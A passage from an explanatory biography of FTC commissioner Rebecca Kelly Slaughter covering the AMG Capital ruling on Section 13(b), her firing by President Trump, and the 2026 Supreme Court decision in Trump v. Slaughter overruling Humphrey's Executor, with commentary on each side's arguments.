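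Scott Tucker, who ran a payday lending business, challenged the practice after a court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion over deceptive loans. On April 22, 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, all nine justices sided with Tucker. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that an injunction concerns future conduct, not money a company has already taken. The Court's other main argument rested on Section 19, which Congress added to the act two years after Section 13(b). Section 19 lets courts order refunds, but unless the company broke a specific rule, the FTC must first complete an administrative case and obtain a final order, then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The Court reasoned that Congress would hardly have written those conditions if the FTC could already avoid them by using Section 13(b). Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal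 Trade Commission* (2021) notes that the justices left it to Congress to decide whether the FTC's remaining powers were adequate.

Slaughter had prepared for the likely loss of Section 13(b), which she gave as one reason for creating the rulemaking group, since the FTC can seek refunds for rule violations without an administrative case. *The Uncertainty Continues* (Gordon, 2021) reports that all four commissioners discussed the threat at a Senate hearing two days before the decision. After the decision, Slaughter said the Court had "ruled in favor of scam artists and dishonest corporations". Armstrong objected that this made villains of judges who had simply read the law. He had a point, since the decision was unanimous and the remedy Slaughter proposed was a new statute.

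She asked for that statute on April 27, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Consumer Protection and Recovery Act* (2022). The bill, from the California Democrat Tony Cárdenas, would state plainly that the FTC can go to federal court to stop illegal conduct, recover illegal profits and repay victims. Slaughter said that 24 pending cases, worth $2.4 billion, relied entirely on Section 13(b) to recover money. She also warned that companies would have less reason to settle and more cases would end in expensive litigation.

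All four commissioners supported restoring the power. Republicans on the House panel did not reject the idea but wanted limits to protect companies' legal rights, and some wanted to combine it with a national privacy law. They also complained that the Democrats had invited Slaughter without the other commissioners.

Slaughter cited the $11.2 billion that Section 13(b) had provided for consumers in five years. But $9.5 billion of that came from one case, against Volkswagen for advertising its diesel cars as clean. In a statement archived on Capitol Releases, senators now compare the $11.2 billion with the $2 billion that the FTC returned in the five years after the ruling. Without Volkswagen, the earlier total is about $1.7 billion, less than the later one. The later money may include payments from older cases or under other laws, so the ruling could still have cost consumers a great deal,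 but the comparison can't show how much.

The House passed the Cárdenas bill in July 2021, but it did not advance after reaching the Senate, according to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protection and Recovery Act* (2021). Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington introduced her own bill in 2022 and made a third attempt in April 2026, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats introduce bill to restore FTC's 13(b) authority* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee noted that the FTC's Republican chair agreed Congress should act quickly. Congress had still not restored the power when House Democrats reintroduced their version that August, more than five years after Slaughter's testimony.

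### In Khan's majority

On June 15, 2021, the Senate confirmed Lina Khan, a law professor known for her criticism of Amazon, and Biden made her the permanent chair the same day. Slaughter remained a commissioner, now in a 3–2 Democratic majority. After Phillips left in October 2022 and Wilson in March 2023, the FTC had no Republicans for almost a year. Slaughter said that she often wondered during that time what Phillips and Wilson would have thought of a proposal.

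Despite her preference for consensus, a bitter dispute arose over Meta, Facebook's parent company. In July 2022 the FTC sued to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual reality fitness app. Meta asked Khan to step aside because, before joining the FTC, she had called for the government to block any further acquisitions by Facebook. The request was serious because commissioners approve complaints and also judge the administrative case if it reaches them on appeal.

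Khan refused. Slaughter supported her in a joint explanation with the third Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. Wilson published a long dissent, arguing that people acting as judges must avoid even the appearance of unfairness and that Khan had announced her verdict in advance. An FTC ethics official had also advised Khan not to take part, but did not find that doing so would in itself break federal ethics rules. The commissioners never had to judge the merger, because a federal court declined to block it in early 2023 and the FTC then dropped the case.

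### The second term

Slaughter's first term had expired in September 2022, but she was still serving when Biden nominated her again on February 13, 2023. The next day Wilson announced that she would resign, citing Khan's conduct in the Meta case among her reasons.

Slaughter appeared at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing that September with two Republican nominees, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. Senators questioned her at length about why she had backed Khan on Meta, and she defended her decision. She said in 2026 that she had not exactly enjoyed the experience, but that commissioners owe Congress and the public an explanation of such choices.

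That answer deals well with secrecy, but the critics' complaint was about fairness. Her side could argue that Khan had criticized Facebook's acquisitions in general, before the Within deal existed, and that a commissioner who had to avoid every company she had written about could do little work. But Khan had argued that the government should block all of Facebook's acquisitions, which would include Within.

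Despite the criticism, the Senate confirmed Slaughter on March 7, 2024, without a roll-call vote, as it had in 2018. Confirming her together with Ferguson and Holyoak gave Republicans a reason to let all three through. Her new seven-year term counted from the end of the old one and was due to expire on September 25, 2029.

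## Removal, the Supreme Court case and work since

President Trump fired Slaughter and the FTC's other Democratic commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, on March 18, 2025. Slaughter had four and a half years left in her second term. Trump had made Andrew Ferguson chair in January, and Khan resigned a few weeks later, leaving two Republicans and two Democrats. Trump had already nominated a third Republican, Mark Meador, but the Senate did not confirm him until April, after the firings.

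A White House personnel official emailed the two commissioners the same message from Trump. It said, "Your continued service on the FTC is inconsistent with my Administration's priorities," according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Slaughter v. Trump* (2025). Trump cited his authority under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers. He did not accuse either commissioner of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the three grounds in the FTC Act, and his lawyers did not claim in court that he had. The judges therefore had to decide only whether the president needed one of those grounds to fire Slaughter, not how well she had done her job.

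Slaughter soon lost access to her email, files and office, and the agency put members of her staff on leave or reassigned them. That month, she testified before a House panel, and she and Bedoya sued.

### Why the law seemed settled

The precedent on her side, Humphrey's Executor, also began with a president who wanted to replace a commissioner. William Humphrey was a combative Republican who had once called the FTC a "bureaucracy gone insane", as Chief Justice John Roberts recounted in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign in 1933 and, when he refused, fired him without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

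Roosevelt had good reason to expect to win, because in *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court had held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required it. But in 1935 the Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. It reasoned that a postmaster did purely executive work, which the president must control, whereas an FTC commissioner had "quasi-legislative" duties, filling in the details of laws for Congress, and "quasi-judicial" duties, helping the courts with antitrust cases. The Court thought an official could hardly carry out these duties impartially if he kept his job only as long as he pleased the president.

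Slaughter's case involved the same agency and the same sentence of the statute as *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but the Court had become much less friendly to protections against removal. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down a similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor* to new situations. It did not overrule the earlier decision, though, and Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by putting a multimember commission in charge of the bureau.

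### Two short returns

Bedoya resigned on June 9, 2025 because he could no longer afford to go without pay, and the rules for commissioners limited what other work he could take. Judge Loren AliKhan dismissed his claims, since he was no longer asking for his job back. On July 17 she ruled for Slaughter, declared the removal "without legal effect", and barred FTC officials from interfering with Slaughter's work.

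Slaughter returned to the agency, as Broadband Breakfast's *Judge Rules Trump Unlawfully Fired FTC Commissioner* (2025) reported, but only briefly. On July 21 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued a stay that suspended AliKhan's ruling to give the court time to consider the government's request for a longer one.

The court refused that request on September 2 by a vote of 2–1. The government admitted that Humphrey's Executor still bound the appeals court, but argued that the FTC's powers had grown beyond those the precedent covered. In the D.C. Circuit's *Slaughter v. Trump* (2025), Judges Patricia Millett and Nina Pillard replied that the FTC of 1935 could already investigate companies, bring complaints against them, order them to stop a practice and issue rules. Its power to seek civil penalties dated only from 1975, but Congress had attached conditions, such as requiring the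 FTC to offer the case to the Justice Department first. They added that only the Supreme Court could overrule its own precedent. Judge Neomi Rao dissented, arguing that the precedent did not protect agencies with considerable executive power.

Slaughter wrote on X that she was eager to get back to work "first thing tomorrow", according to Akin Gump's *D.C. Circuit Reinstates FTC Commissioner Slaughter, Blocking Trump Removal Attempt* (2025). When she returned, she was told that staff could no longer communicate directly with any commissioner except the chair, she said in her *Keynote Remarks* (2026). The rule predated her return, so it was not a response to it. But it hurts a minority commissioner most, because she has to judge cases that the chair's side has prepared.

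On September 5 she voted against dropping the FTC's defense of its ban on noncompete clauses, and lost 3–1. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Regarding the Dismissal of Appeals*, she pointed out that 25,000 of the 26,000 public comments on the proposal favored a categorical ban, and argued that the agency could not abandon a rule without asking for public comment again. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the rule canceled thirty million existing contracts and overrode the laws of all fifty states. Slaughter's procedural argument is doubtful, because a judge had already struck down the rule and the FTC was dropping an appeal rather than repealing the rule. The comments show support for the ban among those who wrote in, but the court case was about whether the FTC had the authority to issue it.

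Three days later Roberts put her out of office again without explanation, as Bloomberg Government's *US Chief Justice Lets Trump Oust FTC Commissioner for Now* (2025) noted. On September 22 the full Court voted 6–3 to keep her out and took the case without waiting for the appeals court to decide it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had "all but overturned" Humphrey's Executor, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing FTC Commissioners* (2025). The justices heard argument on December 8.

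### The decision of June 29, 2026

The Court ruled for Trump by the same 6–3 margin. Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the text of Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do this alone, so other officials act for him. If he cannot fire an official who uses that power badly, Roberts reasoned, he cannot fairly answer to voters for the result. The framers knew state governors who could act only with a council's consent, which made it hard to tell who was to blame for a bad decision. They chose a single president instead. Roberts quoted Akhil Amar on this point, the Yale professor for whom Slaughter had been head teaching assistant.

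Roberts's strongest argument concerned the 1935 decision itself. The Court upheld the commissioners' protection then because it believed the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". Today the agency enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges some cases in-house and sues companies for penalties. In 1988 the Court conceded that, by modern standards, even the FTC of 1935 exercised some executive power. Neither Slaughter nor the dissenting justices denied this, so they had to defend the outcome of Humphrey's Executor without its main reason. Roberts called the precedent "a result in search of a rationale" and overruled what remained of it.

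Slaughter's lawyers argued for a middle position. They accepted that the president can normally fire executive officials, and that some, such as the postmaster in *Myers*, must always be removable at will. But they argued that Congress could place reasonable limits on the removal of other officials by requiring certain causes and procedures, and that a president who follows those procedures is carrying out his duty to execute the laws. They added that Congress had designed agencies for ninety years on the understanding that the Court allowed such limits.

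The argument would have left the government as it was, which is an advantage when the alternative unsettles dozens of agencies. Its weak point is the word "reasonably". Roberts replied that Congress could use such a test to take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, answered that Congress had not done so in the ninety years when Humphrey's Executor was law. She wrote that courts could still step in if Congress kept a president from doing his own constitutional work in areas like war or foreign affairs.

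Sotomayor's strongest argument was historical. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and it leaves the creation of offices to Congress. Roberts relied heavily on a 1789 debate about the heads of the first departments, which ended with Congress accepting that the president could remove them. He concluded that Congress may not restrict that power at all. Sotomayor answered that the House was deciding whether the president needed the Senate's consent, and that Congress could reject a role for the Senate without giving up its own right to limit the grounds for removal.

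Sotomayor quoted the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, who wrote in 2006 that the 1789 decision did not endorse the view that Congress lacked the right to limit the president's removal power. Roberts quoted a later article that Prakash co-wrote, but only a sentence stating that the president had a constitutional power to remove executive officers, which Sotomayor could accept. James Madison gave Roberts better support, having told the House that Congress had "no right to diminish or modify" the power. Even Madison thought there might be strong reasons to protect an official whose duties were partly judicial, though his plan still let the president fire that official.

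Long practice also supported Sotomayor's position. Congress first gave this kind of protection to a multimember regulatory commission in 1887, when it protected the body that oversaw railroads, and more than a dozen presidents accepted the model afterwards. She accused the majority of a "bait and switch", because Congress had given agencies broad powers believing that presidents would not fully control them. The limit of three seats per party also means little if a president can fire everyone from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans.

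Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared part of this worry. Agencies like the FTC write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and presidents can now direct all of this work. An agency can still decide cases in-house, he wrote, "but now the house is white". He wanted the courts to respond by limiting how much power Congress can give agencies. The general rule on algorithms that Slaughter had wanted now looks less attractive to someone with her views, because a president could dictate its contents. If the courts adopted Gorsuch's limits, the FTC might not be able to write the rule.

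The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, reasoning that the Fed follows a tradition of independence that began with the first national banks.

### The keynote and the Amazon settlement

Slaughter had set out the practical case for independent commissions in an essay in The Regulatory Review on March 2, 2026, while the justices were considering her case. She drew on it on August 3 in her first public speech as a former commissioner, the keynote at a Washington conference on the FTC after the ruling. She argued that removal protection guards against corruption, makes the majority deal with opposing views, encourages agreements that can outlast an administration, and lets the public see why commissioners disagree.

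The first of these benefits does not depend only on the minority. Slaughter praised Joseph Simons, the Republican chairman in Trump's first term, who reportedly refused the president's demands to use the agency against political speech. She thought he could refuse because Trump was not yet willing to ignore the law and fire him. After March 2025, she argued, every commissioner from the president's own party knew that refusing him could get them fired.

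Slaughter cited the form companies file before a large merger as an example of a lasting agreement. Late in the Biden administration, the three Democrats could have adopted the version they preferred, but they negotiated one that the Republicans would support. She was sure that the new leadership would have thrown out a party-line form the day after the inauguration. The compromise survived the change of president, although litigation had left its future uncertain by the time she spoke.

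She illustrated the danger of corruption by comparing two settlements. When the FTC settled with Facebook in 2019, she thought the terms were too weak but did not suspect political pressure. She and Chopra had seen the evidence and would have reported anything improper in their dissents.

In late September 2025, with Slaughter out of office again, the FTC reached a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon, which it had accused of trapping customers who wanted to cancel their Prime subscriptions. The FTC's staff had won several rulings before the trial, and the case settled days after the trial opened. Amazon and the executives named in the case admitted no liability. According to Slaughter, the company had given $2 million to Trump's inauguration and an undisclosed amount to his White House ballroom, and had paid Melania Trump $40 million for the rights to a documentary.

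Slaughter asked whether the Amazon settlement was the best result for consumers or a favor to a donor, and answered, "I do not know." She argued that the public could not tell, because nobody outside the majority had seen the confidential evidence. Her caution was right. The gifts and the timing are grounds for suspicion, but they do not show that anyone changed the terms to benefit Amazon. The lack of an admission proves little, since Facebook had not admitted wrongdoing either.

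This is a good argument for having a minority commissioner, but removal protection never guaranteed one. The FTC had no Republicans for almost a year under Khan, while the protection was still in force, though in that case Phillips and Wilson had left by choice.

Ferguson agreed with Slaughter about the value of dissent. In an interview shortly before the firings, which she quoted in her keynote, he said he had written more than 400 pages of dissents as a minority commissioner and added, "I think that that adds value." But someone can value dissents and still think a president must be able to fire the people who write them. The main defense of the ruling is Roberts's argument about accountability. He wrote that protecting an agency from the president does not protect it from politics and often makes it more obedient to Congress. When the president is in charge, voters at least know whom to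 punish for the agency's decisions.

One of Slaughter's own stories supports him. While she worked in the Senate, she tried to persuade the Democratic chair of another independent commission to stay on when Trump first took office, so that Democrats would keep their majority. The chair rudely refused because "that was not done". The statute would have allowed the chair to stay, and only custom prevented it. Slaughter told the story to show that the custom had worked, and she accepted that control of the FTC should change when the presidency does.

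Slaughter warned that if no Democrat sits on the FTC in January 2029, the ruling could force a new Democratic president to choose between a chair from the other party and an agency with no commissioners. She did not claim to have a replacement for removal protection, but she noted that the Court had not forbidden the practices that protection had supported. For instance, she suggested that Congress write equal access to staff into law.

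When asked whether she regretted a lawsuit that ended up destroying the precedent she relied on, Slaughter said no. Trump would have removed her anyway, she said, but it would have happened "with my assent, rather than over my objection". The suit had also forced the justices to explain their reasoning in opinions that others could examine and challenge. Her answer is convincing, though it leaves out that a Supreme Court ruling binds every court, whereas an unchallenged firing would have left the precedent standing for someone else to use. Even without her suit, the question would probably have reached the justices soon, because Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had fired from the National Labor Relations Board, was already suing when Slaughter lost her job.

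When asked at the conference whether she would ever get another job, Slaughter said, "Hopefully!" The following month, she was named a senior fellow at the Center for Law and Public Trust at New York University's law school.
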